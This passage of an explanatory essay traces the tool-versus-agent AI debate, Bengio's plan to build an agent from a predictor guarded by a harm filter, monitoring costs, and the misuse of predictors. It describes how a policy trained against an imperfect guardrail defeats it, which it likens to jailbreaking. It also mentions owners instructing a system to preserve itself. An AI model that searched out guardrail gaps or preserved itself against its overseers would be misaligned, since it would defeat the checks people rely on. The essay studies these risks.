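Waiting for a person also holds a process back more as the software improves. If people take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, then by Amdahl's law no improvement in the rest can make it more than 1/h times as fast. If a regulator's approvals take half the time, even an infinitely fast system can only double the present speed. Gwern, who wrote the essay, also doubts that the person's check stays useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about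 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The argument about capability is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, tools and amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions absent from the human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act. He acknowledges that this holds only for an agent that has learned when acting is unhelpful. His claim is also only about ability, so the regulator still could not be sure that an agent able to leave the bank alone would have done so.

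In 2023, participants in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* compared these forecasts with events. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged that Gwern was winning, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. That judgement looks stronger now that chat assistants have become agents that work for hours, as happened over 2025 and 2026. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that building agents makes business sense because users want them. Bengio, who spent years promoting predictors that don't act, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the world is demanding and building agents.

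The economic half of Gwern's argument has therefore held up well, but the half about capability is harder to judge. The new agents acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, before they took any action. Gwern answers that people pursuing goals wrote most of this text, so predicting it is already a way of learning to act. He had considered the danger of agents inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on prediction, could imitate agents. But AlphaFold and weather models are still tools, and they do very well at tasks where taking actions would help little.

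These developments don't refute Drexler either, because he expected fast decisions to be automated and his prediction was about strategic ones. But the boundary between decisions that are automated and those left to people can move. Gwern writes that the US military had promised to keep a person in every decision to kill, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

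Karnofsky considered that competitors might build agents to gain power quickly. He thought this called for security measures to stop them, since people reckless enough to do it would be unlikely to use any theory of safe agents. He was assuming that building an agent would clearly violate accepted standards of caution. Agents are now normal commercial products, so many developers who want to be careful also need to know how to make them safe.

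### Building an agent from Scientist AI's predictor

Wiblin told Bengio that people once criticised Scientist AI because anyone could turn it into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal. Bengio replied that he intends to do this himself. He and his colleagues had already allowed for it by assigning any agency to the scaffold and its guardrail.

The new agent would query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. A single combined probability isn't enough to make the choice safe. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of saving the bank and a 90% chance of avoiding a wider panic, while another has chances of 70% and 99.9%. If the two results are independent, the first plan has the higher combined probability, 81% against about 70%, but it also has a 10% chance of causing a panic. A separate guardrail on harm could reject that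 plan before the scaffold compares the remaining ones.

That guardrail will sometimes be wrong, and a strong search makes its errors matter more. If 100 of 1,000 proposed plans are harmful and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful plans, about one harmful plan will get through, and it may have the highest score. The problem gets worse if the policy that proposes actions is trained separately and learns from past rejections. Bengio compares this to jailbreaking, in which people search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. He considers it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against a policy trained to defeat it.

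Bengio would instead train the policy and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers different kinds of question. Training would keep the policy away from cases where the guardrail is unreliable, and the system would estimate its uncertainty and reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. He claims that the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a goal that is both harmful and "challenging", meaning that a randomly initialised network could achieve it only by extraordinary luck.

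This claim goes further than the published theorem, which relies on consequence-invariant training. A policy has to select actions for their predicted effects, so a network that both predicts and acts seems to need a different argument. Bengio says he can adapt the same mathematics. Until he publishes the adaptation, nobody else can check whether the predictor would stay honest despite the agent's goals.

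The nearer-term step is to use the predictor as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Wiblin estimated, and Bengio roughly agreed, that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches would double the computing cost. Bengio thinks a monitor could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. The later step, a full agent, would need about as much computing power as the leading systems, which is more than LawZero can afford.

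### Accurate answers and the people who ask for them

None of these designs prevents misuse, and a more accurate predictor would be more useful to a short seller who wants to know which rumour would most damage a bank. Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, warned that an oracle working as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, which the operator might not use for the common good.

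A question-answerer gives such a person more help per question than a predictor does. It can explain a procedure, define the terms, suggest what to try when a step fails and point out an option the user hadn't thought of. A predictor gives only a probability, so if the short seller asks whether a certain rumour would cause a run and gets the answer 12%, he still has to think of a better rumour himself.

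However, he can ask repeatedly, like the scaffold in the predictor loop. He can submit 1,000 rumours and keep the one with the highest probability. A procedure with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions, but if the predictor gives useful probabilities for unfinished procedures, he can choose one step at a time, and 100 questions may be enough to find a good version. Repeated queries probably help experts more than beginners, because the user must be able to list the options and carry out the result. That advantage shrinks if a language model can write the list.

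Narrow scientific predictors can also be misused, even though they output only a number or a shape. A model that predicts how poisonous a compound is lets a drug company discard dangerous candidates, but it would also let someone who wants to make a poison find them. The model gives the same score in both cases, so restricting its output to a number doesn't prevent the harmful use. To do that, its owner would have to control who can ask, how often, and about what.

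A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers helps, but it can also leak information, because the short seller can learn from a refusal which rumours deserve a closer look. Refusing whole topics would reveal less than refusing individual answers, but it would also deny those answers to the regulator.

Direct evidence on how much free text helps beginners is limited. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work. The core task was completed by 5.2% of those with access to language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, which fits four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial found no benefit from the models, but with so few successes it couldn't rule out a near doubling of the success rate. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better.

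The trial used models from mid-2025, and an agent that works for hours might help a novice differently from a chat assistant. The trial also doesn't show what experts could gain. But its low completion rates suggest that written explanations were far from enough for most beginners, who still had to do the physical work themselves.

Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent accidental loss of control. His guarantee wouldn't stop an owner from removing the guardrail or telling the system to preserve itself. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, to share its benefits, and not to use it to dominate one another.
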